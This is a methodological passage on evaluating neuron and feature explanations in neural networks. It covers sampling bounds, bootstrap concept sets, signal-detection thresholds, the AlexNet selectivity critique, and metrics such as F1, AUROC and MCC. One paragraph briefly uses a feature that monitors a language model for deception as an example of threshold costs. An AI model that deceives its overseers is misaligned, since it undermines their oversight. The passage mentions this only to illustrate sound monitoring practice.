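Even with perfect labels, a researcher can choose the wrong concept for a neuron if there are too few labels. Yan and colleagues calculate how many are enough by treating neuron identification, the search for the concept that best matches a neuron, as machine learning in reverse. The researcher searches for a concept that fits a fixed neuron, whereas a training algorithm searches for a network that fits fixed labels. Both searches use a limited sample, so a candidate can score best by luck, and Yan and colleagues use error bounds from learning theory to account for this.

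For one concept chosen in advance, the measured score lies within a margin r of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ, where

r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

and n is the effective number of examples, which depends on the score:

| Score | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | All inputs |
| AUROC | All inputs × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) |
| IoU | Inputs where the component fires, the concept is present, or both |
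| Precision | Inputs where the component fires |
| Hit rate (recall) | Inputs where the concept is present |

The formula for accuracy is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Precision is accuracy on only the inputs where the component fires, so the same bound applies with a smaller n. The hit rate and IoU are also accuracies on subsets of the inputs, so the bound applies to them in the same way.

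A search over many concepts needs all the margins to hold at once. The probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). If each of |C| concepts has a failure probability of δ/|C|, the total is at most δ, and the margin becomes √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ). With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) is 10.6, so the margin is √(10.6 / 2,000) = 0.07 with 1,000 effective examples and √(10.6 / 100) = 0.33 with 50. The margins for a single concept would be 0.04 and 0.19, so searching 1,000 concepts less than doubles them. The true score of the highest-scoring concept can be lower than the best available by up to twice the margin, which is 0.15 with 1,000 effective examples and 0.65 with 50.

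Fifty examples is a realistic number, since the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 50 photographs in each of its 1,000 classes. The hit rate and the AUROC for one of these classes each have a margin of 0.33. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,100 examples of every class.

These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are often smaller. In simulations of a concept present in one input in a thousand, Yan and colleagues found that AUROC and the hit rate had much larger errors than precision and IoU. But AUROC did much better on the final-layer neurons of a real image classifier, perhaps because those neurons separate their own classes so well. Accuracy had the smallest errors in the simulations, but it is still a poor measure for rare concepts, because a component that never fired would be 99.9% accurate.

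The bounds assume a finite list of concepts and a random sample from the population of interest. Yan and colleagues' project page adds that the score must lie between 0 and 1. Adding near misses by hand makes the sample non-random unless the researcher reweights them. If a language model generates a label after seeing the neuron's activity, there is no fixed list of concepts to count, and the label needs testing on new inputs. The margin covers only sampling error, so a larger dataset doesn't fix bad labels.

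### Returning a set of concepts

When the best two concepts have nearly the same score, naming only one overstates the evidence. Yan and colleagues' method, Bootstrap Explanation, returns a set of concepts instead. It draws, say, 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, each as large as the original, and runs the identification method on each. It then adds concepts to the set, starting with the one that scored best in the most runs, until the set accounts for a chosen number of runs, such as 95.

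They applied it to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which relies on an image-and-text model rather than human labels, on three image networks:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: runs won by the top concept | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| Network Dissection: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top concept | 67% | 51% | 54% |
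| CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, then, a slightly different sample would usually have changed a single label from Network Dissection. The 90% refers to coverage of the runs, not the probability that the set contains the right concept, which nobody knows for these neurons.

Yan and colleagues offer a theorem for that probability, which rests on two assumptions. The right concept must be on the list, and its true score must exceed every other concept's by at least a gap Δ. The second assumption may fail for near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy". If both hold, the theorem gives an upper limit on how often a single run picks the wrong concept. With 1,000 concepts and a gap of 0.1, that limit is below 0.1% for 3,000 effective examples, but 1,000 effective examples give no useful limit. If the right concept were missing from a set covering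 95 of 100 runs, at most five runs could have chosen it, which is very unlikely if each run is usually right.

This last step treats the runs as independent, but they all resample the same inputs, so an unrepresentative dataset can bias all 100 in the same way. The published formula also appears to contain an error, because it gives no guarantee when all 100 runs agree. The set is still a useful measure of how much a label depends on the particular sample, but its 95% does not mean a 95% chance that it contains the right concept.

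## Setting the activation threshold with signal detection theory

Once the inputs have labels, the researcher has to decide how active a component must be to count as firing. The researcher can use signal detection theory to calculate this threshold from how well the component separates inputs with the concept from those without it, how common the concept is, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

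### Two distributions and a criterion

The theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and its classic text is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Psychologists used the theory to study people who had to say whether a faint light or sound was present. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, explains the standard model. On each trial, the observer gets one number that sums up the evidence. The number varies from trial to trial but tends to be higher when the signal is present. The observer says yes whenever it exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. For a network component, the number is its activity, the signal is the concept, and the criterion is the activation threshold.

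The simplest version assumes that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve both with and without the signal. The two curves have the same spread but different means, and d-prime is the distance between the means in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The formula works because the threshold lies −z(false-alarm rate) standard deviations above the mean for inputs without the concept and z(hit rate) below the mean for inputs with it, and the two distances add up to the gap between the means. In Landy's example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without. The rates are 0.78 and 0.35, so d-prime is 0.78 + 0.39 = 1.17. (That z(0.78) is also 0.78 is a coincidence.)

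Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change d-prime. Each value of d-prime therefore has its own ROC curve, and the threshold determines the point on that curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The AUROC is 0.76 for a d-prime of 1, 0.92 for 2 and 0.98 for 3.

Accuracy alone doesn't separate sensitivity from criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to whole language models deciding whether to call a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. They distinguished examples that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, and differed mainly in their criterion. Two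 components of a network can differ in the same way, in which case moving one component's threshold removes most of the difference.

A glossary in *Represented but misread* (2026) warns that "sensitivity" means d-prime to a psychologist and the hit rate to a machine learning researcher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the word in the second sense, for how reliably an SAE feature fires when its concept is present. Sources also measure the criterion from different zero points. Landy uses the mean of the no-signal curve, while Dong and colleagues use the midpoint between the signal and no-signal curves.

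### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose a component has activity x on some input. If it counts as firing and the concept is absent, the researcher pays the cost of a false alarm. If it counts as silent and the concept is present, the researcher pays the cost of a miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

cost of a miss × P(present | x) > cost of a false alarm × P(absent | x)

Bayes' rule says that P(present | x) is proportional to the prevalence π times p(x | present), the height at x of the curve for inputs with the concept. P(absent | x) is proportional to (1 − π) times p(x | absent). Substituting and rearranging gives

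p(x | present) / p(x | absent) > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this activity is with the concept than without it. Call the right side β. With two normal curves of equal spread, and activity measured in standard deviations from the mean without the concept, the likelihood ratio reaches β at

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

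The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second term raises the threshold when the concept is rare or false alarms are especially harmful, and lowers it when misses are especially harmful.

Take a component with a d-prime of 3 and a concept present in 1% of inputs. In 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the model predicts the following:

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
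|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (β = 1) | 1.50 | 93 | 7 | 661 | 12% |
| A miss costs ten false alarms (β = 9.9) | 2.26 | 77 | 23 | 117 | 40% |
| Equal costs (β = 99) | 3.03 | 49 | 51 | 12 | 80% |

At the midpoint, seven of every eight firings are wrong, even though the usual measures look excellent, with a hit rate of 93%, a false-alarm rate of 6.7% and an AUROC of 0.98. This happens because the 6.7% applies to 9,900 inputs and the 93% to only 100. The equal-cost threshold makes 63 errors instead of 668, but it misses half the examples. A component that never fired would make 100 errors. If the concept were present in one input in a thousand, the equal-cost threshold would rise to 3.80 and catch only 21% of examples, with a precision of 75%.

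A balanced test set hides all of this. If half the inputs contained the concept, the midpoint would be the equal-cost optimum and its precision would be 93%. A researcher who tests on balanced data should therefore recompute precision for the prevalence expected in use:

precision = π × hit rate / (π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

How bad each kind of error is depends on what the component is used for. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are rare, which is a reason for a high criterion, but missing one is a disaster, which is a reason for a low one. The same tradeoff applies to monitoring a language model for deception. If a person reads every flagged transcript, and missing a real case is about a hundred times worse than reading a harmless one, the midpoint threshold, with its 12% precision, is about right. But the same threshold would be a poor basis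 for telling readers that the feature fires on deception.

### Activity that does not follow a bell curve

Psychologists need the bell curves because they see only a person's yes or no, or at best a confidence rating, and have to infer the evidence behind it. Interpretability researchers can record the component's activity directly on every input. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about a model's confidence in its own answers, which is also directly observable. Researchers therefore don't have to assume a curve, and a bell curve would fit SAE features badly, because a typical feature is exactly zero on most inputs and has a long tail of positive values on the rest.

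The activations of AlexNet's butterfly unit have the same shape. The unit is at zero on 596,734 of the 721,536 images, or 83%, and Gale and colleagues note that exponential curves describe its activity better than a normal curve. Under the equal-variance model, d-prime should be the same at any threshold. At the top-60 threshold, with 59 hits and one false alarm, d-prime is 3.0. Counting every activation above zero as firing gives 1,169 hits and 123,633 false alarms, and d-prime drops to 2.5. The 3.0 figure also depends on a single false alarm. With no false alarms, the formula would return infinity, which happens easily when a feature is sparse and the sample is small. The usual fix, which Landy describes, is to add half an observation to each of the four boxes.

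Directions can also depart from the model in the shape of their distributions. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly individual text tokens and image patches align with directions for labelled concepts. Tokens outside the concept followed a roughly normal curve centred on zero. Most tokens inside the concept overlapped with that curve, and a minority formed a long upper tail instead of a second bell curve. On one image dataset, when the threshold was set so that 2% of tokens outside the concept exceeded it, only about 40% of tokens inside the concept did, even in the best layer.

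That would be a poor detector of tokens, but it can still be a good detector of whole images, since one token in the tail is enough. Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if any token passed the threshold. With directions from a Llama model, this gave an F1 of 0.83 on the COCO image collection, compared with 0.67 when they averaged over tokens. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5 to 10% of in-concept tokens passed the threshold. Lower thresholds caused too many false alarms. SAE features, by contrast, gave similar results whatever share of the tail was counted, probably because SAE training already encourages sparse activity. The popular threshold of zero is therefore less risky for SAE features than for directions, but it may not be the best choice for a particular feature.

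The likelihood-ratio rule still holds if the activations don't follow bell curves, because its derivation doesn't assume them. But a single threshold may no longer be enough. If the likelihood ratio does not keep rising with activity, the best rule may be to count the unit as firing only when its activity falls within a band of values. Gale and colleagues examined a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that averaged 72.5 on images of buses and 22.8 on all other images, yet none of the 100 images that activated it most showed a bus. This is weak evidence, because only 300 of the 100,000 images showed buses, but it suggests that something other than buses drives the unit's highest values.

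In practice, the researcher can try every threshold on labelled data, weight the misses and false alarms by how bad each kind of error is, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. On the empirical ROC curve, this is the point where the slope equals β. For the butterfly unit, lowering the threshold from the top 60 to zero adds 1,110 hits and 123,632 false alarms. Zero is the better of the two only if the researcher considers missing a Monarch worse than 111 false alarms.

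When the concept is rare, a plot of precision against hit rate is easier to read than the ROC curve, which squeezes the important region into a narrow strip at its left edge. In the worked example, precision rises from 12% to 80% as the false-alarm rate falls from 6.7% to 0.12%. Estimating such small rates takes many inputs without the concept, because about 8,000 of them would produce only ten false alarms at the equal-cost threshold. The threshold also needs testing on inputs that were not used to choose it. Goldberg and colleagues, for instance, tuned theirs on validation data and reported results on a separate test set.

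Neuroscientists have long worked this way. In experiments that Landy describes, Newsome and colleagues recorded single neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain while dots moved in each neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one. To find out how much they could learn about the motion from a single neuron, they compared its spike-count histograms for the two directions without fitting a curve to either.

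### One unit, several verdicts

The study that reported the butterfly unit is still the fullest demonstration of how much the choice of measure matters. Gale and colleagues (*Vision Research*, 2020) applied several measures to each of 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. One was the precision score used by Zhou and colleagues, under which a unit is a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same thing.

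| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of one class excites the unit more than any other image does | No unit qualified |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class that excites the unit more than any image outside the class | 0.08 for the best unit |
| Precision | Largest share of one class among the 60 most active images | 0.98 for the butterfly unit |
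| CCMAS | (mean activity for the class − mean for the rest) / (sum of the two means) | 0.92 for the butterfly unit |
| Maximum informedness | Largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold | 0.82 for the butterfly unit, 0.91 for the best unit |

The measures were only loosely related. Across units, precision had a correlation of 0.38 with CCMAS and 0.15 with maximum informedness.

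Gale and colleagues base their case against calling the butterfly unit (fc6.1199 in their numbering) a detector partly on two thresholds, each of which exaggerates a weakness. At the top-60 threshold, the unit's hit rate is only 5%, but a perfect Monarch detector would do hardly better because only 60 images pass. The low hit rate reflects a flaw in the 0.75 precision rule, which uses too few images to distinguish this unit from a perfect detector. It is not evidence that the unit misses Monarchs at a more sensible threshold.

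At the other threshold, which maximizes informedness, Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of firings are wrong. Medical researchers know informedness as Youden's J. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that J treats the two kinds of error as equally bad only when half of the population has the disease, though Youden believed it always did. In general, maximizing J treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. For Monarchs that ratio is 580, so the threshold allows a great many false alarms. A unit that fitted the bell-curve model with a d-prime of 3 would also be wrong on about 98% of its firings at this threshold. It would need a d-prime of about 5.9 to be right half the time.

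Smits objects to using J by default, but not to using it for a cheap screening test whose only consequence is a visit to the doctor.

The 99% figure is also slightly too high. The unit's activation is zero for 72 Monarch images. The threshold must be above zero, since otherwise every image would pass and informedness would be zero, so at most 1,169 Monarch images can pass, a hit rate of 0.942. With informedness at 0.82, the false-alarm rate is then at most 0.122, or about 87,900 images. The share of firings that are false alarms is therefore at most 87,900 / (87,900 + 1,169) = 98.7%. A lower hit rate would make this share smaller, because the false-alarm rate would have to fall by the same amount. For the unit with informedness of 0.91, which also responds to Monarchs and for which the paper also gives "over 99%", the maximum is about 98%. A share above 99% is correct for the butterfly unit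 only if every activation above zero counts as firing. This small error does not change the paper's conclusion.

Checking whether *any* threshold works gives better evidence. Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable person might call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. None of their measures tests this directly. Recall at perfect precision comes closest, but one odd or mislabelled image can greatly lower it, so they also measured recall with 5% of firings allowed to be wrong. The results were similarly low. For the butterfly unit, the two values of d-prime allow a rough estimate. If its d-prime at a hit rate of one half is between 2.5 and 3.0, its precision there is between about 13% and 41%, so it would fail the standard, though by less than "99% wrong" suggests.

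This standard is much harder to meet for a rare concept. Under the bell-curve model, a unit needs a d-prime of about 3.1 to meet it for Monarchs and 2.6 for a concept in 1% of images. If half the images contain the concept, any d-prime above zero is enough. A unit that counts as a detector on a balanced test set therefore may not count as one on ordinary data.

### What average activity misses

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) has the opposite problem to the 0.75 rule, because it uses every image but only averages their activations. Morcos and colleagues adapted it from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They cautioned that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which gave similar results.

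Gale and colleagues found a worse problem with CCMAS. When a unit is at zero on most images, its average on images outside a class is close to zero, so almost any class that occasionally excites it gets a high score. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 on its 100 most active images. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, though the most common class among its top images was orangutans. A unit that responds to a single image of a class and to nothing else gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. But a unit whose activity is high for everything, and slightly higher for every member of one class, gets 0.06, even though a threshold could separate that class without error.

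They also looked at 49 units in GoogLeNet and in VGG-16, a third classifier. Network Dissection had labelled these units as bus detectors because their activations overlapped outlined buses enough to pass its cutoff. For each unit, at most 58 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. Nearly all bus images activated these units, but so did a large share of other images.

### Asking people what a unit responds to

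Some researchers judge a unit by looking at images generated to excite it as much as possible, a method called activation maximization. Gale and colleagues ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of such images. For each of 3,299 units, they generated 100 images, arranged them in a grid, and asked five or six people whether the grid showed a common object, animal or place, and if so, which one.

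| | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those, name matches the most active image | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of those, name matches the class with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The output units provide a check on the method because training assigns each of them a class, and people usually named that class correctly from the generated images. They seldom recognized anything in the images for hidden units. When they did, they usually agreed on a name that did not match the photographs that activated the unit most. A recognizable generated image is therefore weak evidence about which real images activate a hidden unit.

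One of those units also shows a limit of the study, which tested only for ImageNet's classes. People saw dogs in the unit's generated images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". ImageNet gives each breed of dog its own class, so a unit that fired on every dog and nothing else would have low precision for any one breed and would count as unselective by the study's measures. Zhou and colleagues' raters, by contrast, were free to answer "dog". The results show that AlexNet's hidden units are poor detectors of ImageNet's classes, but some may detect broader or narrower things. Gale and colleagues think that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

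### The wider debate and later use

When the study appeared, researchers were already debating a separate question, whether selective units matter to the network. Leavitt and Morcos addressed it in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which Gale and colleagues cite. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), published a few months after the study, concludes that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and sometimes do better without it. That conclusion has no bearing on how well a given unit detects a given class.

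*Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) still measures selectivity with CCMAS, but lists Gale and colleagues' objection to the measure among the paper's limitations.

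## Choosing a score for the match between component and concept

A researcher labelling a component usually compares candidate concepts, and is most likely to choose a wrong one when it is nearly right. For example, a channel that fires on dogs and cats could be mistaken for a dog detector or an animal detector. A useful score ranks the right concept above those that are too narrow or too broad.

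In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Candidate concept | Images showing it | Hit rate | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
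| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hit rate is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the neuron fires on every example of each. Precision is perfect for "pet" and "animal", because everything that excites the neuron is a pet, and therefore an animal. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other three concepts. The paper uses "recall" for what is called precision here, and "precision" for the hit rate.

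### One framework for 19 methods

Oikarinen and colleagues describe any evaluation of how well a component matches a concept as having three parts: an activation vector, a concept vector and a metric. The activation vector lists the component's activity on each input, and the concept vector lists the probability that each input contains the concept. The metric is a formula that computes a single score from the two vectors.

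This framework covers 19 earlier methods. Asking people whether a neuron's top images show a concept measures precision, with the human answers as the concept vector. Network Dissection measures IoU, with one entry per pixel. In a third method, a language model predicts the neuron's activity from an explanation, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. The methods differ only in the metric, the source of the labels, the unit each entry describes (an image, a pixel or a token) and the choice of inputs. The framework does not cover explanations of how a component affects the model's output.

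### The missing and extra labels tests

To compare metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues took components with a known or presumed concept and deliberately spoiled the labels:

1. They computed the score with the correct labels.
2. For the **Missing Labels Test**, they switched each positive label to negative with a probability of one half. This imitates a concept that is too narrow.
3. For the **Extra Labels Test**, they kept every positive label and made randomly chosen negatives positive, until there were about twice as many positives. This imitates a concept that is too broad.
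4. They recomputed the score and counted the share of components for which it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They ran both tests in eight settings, which covered output and hidden neurons of image classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places365 (a collection of scenes), two sets of detectors of bird attributes, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also simulated neurons that matched their concepts exactly, for concepts present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed if its score fell in more than 90% of cases on both tests, for the real components on average and for the simulated neurons.

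The table gives the averages for real components. "Reversed" means the metric treats the component's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction.

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC, reversed | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
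| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| AUROC, reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy, reversed | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
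| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Spearman (rank) correlation, top-and-random sampling | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against hit rate. The reversed version, which uses the label to predict the component's activity, passes, and the paper calls it simply AUPRC. The version that uses the component's activity to predict the label is borderline, because it failed in simulation when the concept was present in about half of the inputs.

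F1 and IoU have a weakness that the averages don't show. On the output neurons of the Places365 classifier, removing labels lowered both scores for only 57% of neurons, probably because the activation threshold was strict. When a component fires on far fewer inputs than contain the concept, removing half of the labels removes about half of the hits and half of the misses, so F1 hardly changes. For the AlexNet butterfly unit at its top-60 threshold, the expected F1 would fall only from 0.091 to 0.087, and removing a random half of the labels would lower F1 by more than 0.001 only about 60% of the time.

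### Why the other metrics fail

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show pets and a neuron fires on exactly those 100, always with an activity of 1. Three sets of labels give these scores:

| Labels | Precision | Hit rate | AUROC | Mean activation difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 of the pets | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| The pets and 100 other images | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

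If half of the 100 pet images are missing their label, the neuron appears to raise 50 false alarms. AUROC uses the false-alarm rate, which is only 0.5% because there are 9,950 images without the label, so AUROC falls by only about 0.0025. The mean activation difference is the average activity on inputs with the concept minus the average on the rest. The 50 unlabelled pets barely raise the second average, because the other 9,900 images are all at zero. F1 compares the 50 false alarms with the 50 hits, so it falls by a third however rare the concept is.

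The failures therefore come mostly from rarity. If half of the images showed pets, removing half of the labels would lower AUROC to 0.83, an obvious drop. In simulations with concepts present in at least 10% of inputs, precision was almost the only metric to fail the Extra Labels Test. Precision fails it at any frequency, because extra labels can never turn a correct firing into a wrong one. It remains popular because people need to label only the inputs that activate the component most.

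Top-and-random sampling is meant to reduce labelling without ignoring inputs outside the top activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, the Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels to another 1%, on which an ideal neuron does not activate. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. This closely matches the simulation, where correlation fell in 22.6% of trials. The sampling may also explain why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well on a correlation measured this way.

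Researchers can safely oversample the top activations if they correct for it, as Oikarinen and colleagues did in their crowd-sourcing study by weighting each answer. They found that choosing inputs by activation alone, with the same correction, still beat uniform sampling when no labelling model was available to guide the choice.

AUROC hardly changes when labels are missing, and this failure can be useful when the labels are known to be incomplete. Some methods, for example, generate images of a concept and treat every image in an ordinary dataset as a negative, though some of those images also show the concept. But AUROC can't rule out a concept label that is too narrow, so the researcher also needs a measure of precision.

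Combining scores with opposite weaknesses often works. F1, which combines precision with the hit rate, passed both simulated tests, and so did the harmonic mean of AUROC and reversed AUROC.

Comparing whole distributions of activity can reveal differences that averages hide. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if a neuron's activity has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Their score weights all concepts equally, however rare they are, so like AUROC it can be high even when false alarms outnumber hits. It also doesn't identify which concept a neuron matches. Because they assign a distance of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations come from one concept, a neuron that fired only once would get a perfect score.

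### What passing does not establish

Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Random changes to labels imitate real concepts only crudely, but the five metrics also passed when the tests used narrower and broader classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For hidden neurons, the researchers took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which may have favoured IoU and F1.

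They also checked how well each metric picks out the right concept for neurons whose concept is known, mostly output neurons. In ten settings, they scored every neuron-concept pair and measured how consistently correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, reversed AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81 each, AUROC 0.76, and precision 0.67.

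Balanced accuracy and the hit rate both fail the Missing Labels Test, but they came within 0.01 of F1. For one set of bird-attribute detectors, AUROC scored 0.90 and F1 only 0.64. Each of those attributes appears in at least 5% of the images, so AUROC's problem with rare concepts was milder. AUROC also doesn't need an activation threshold. F1 does, and the researchers set it at the same top share of activations for every neuron in a setting. These results are weaker evidence about hidden neurons, which may behave differently.

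Cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activity, a flaw that neither test reveals. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute detectors reduced cosine similarity's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the paper's tables (its text gives 0.99 and 0.01), and left all the other metrics unchanged. A neuron with a high average activity gets a high cosine similarity with any concept that is nearly always present. But the next layer can cancel a constant shift, so the average is little evidence of what the neuron does. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each vector's mean before computing cosine similarity.

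Correlation is therefore a good default for ranking concepts, but it does not measure how well a component detects a concept. Suppose a component fires on every example of a rare concept and on nothing else, with an activity of 1 on half of those examples and 10 on the other half. It is a perfect detector at any threshold between 0 and 1, yet its correlation with the label is only about 0.77. F1 at a stated threshold is a more direct score for a detection claim.

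A component can also get a high F1 by detecting something that often appears with the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to human labels for bird attributes and everyday objects. They then edited photographs to change one attribute or remove one object, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For one type of SAE trained on birds, F1 (measured relative to an untrained SAE) rose as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Among SAEs trained on everyday scenes, those with higher F1 for single features tended to respond less to the edits. These results are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show which individual labels were wrong.

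Klotz and colleagues also built groups of up to three features, counting a group as firing when any member did. They got the best matches by using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, to choose members and then scoring the group with F1. Favoring precision when choosing members makes sense because other members can catch the examples that one misses.

### Matthews correlation and kappa

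F1 ignores correct rejections. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four boxes of the table:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(firings × silences × inputs with the concept × inputs without it)

*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) explains that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no lists. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated neurons that either fired or did not, so their simulation result for correlation also applies to MCC. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators and corrects for chance, can also compare firing with labels. In the pet example, either set of spoiled labels reduces kappa from 1 to 0.66.

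For rare concepts, using all four boxes makes less difference than one might expect. Crall proves that as correct rejections grow without limit, MCC approaches √(precision × hit rate), a result ecologists had already noted under other names. Kappa approaches F1 under the same condition. MCC therefore gives a higher score than kappa or F1 to a component whose precision and hit rate are far apart. At its top-60 threshold, the butterfly unit has an MCC of 0.22, but its F1 and kappa are both 0.09. The lower figure is the better guide to whether the unit detects Monarchs, since it misses 95% of them.

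All these scores depend on prevalence. Take a component with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and test it on two sets of 10,000 inputs. In one set, half of the inputs contain the concept:

| Prevalence 50% | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 4,500 | 250 |
| Silent | 500 | 4,750 |

In the other, 1% do:

| Prevalence 1% | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
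| Fires | 90 | 495 |
| Silent | 10 | 9,405 |

The component and its threshold are the same, but most of the scores are very different:

| Score | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| IoU | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports the same pattern across thousands of combinations of prevalence and error rates. F1 rises with prevalence, while MCC and kappa are lower when a condition is very rare or very common. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) warns that this dependence makes MCC hard to compare across datasets.

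AUROC, like balanced accuracy, does not change with prevalence if activity within each group stays the same. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends it for its consistency, which is a good reason to use it when comparing one component across datasets. But a component with a high AUROC can still be wrong on most of its firings. A simple solution is to report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the prevalence and the number of inputs, from which a reader can rebuild the whole table, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out.

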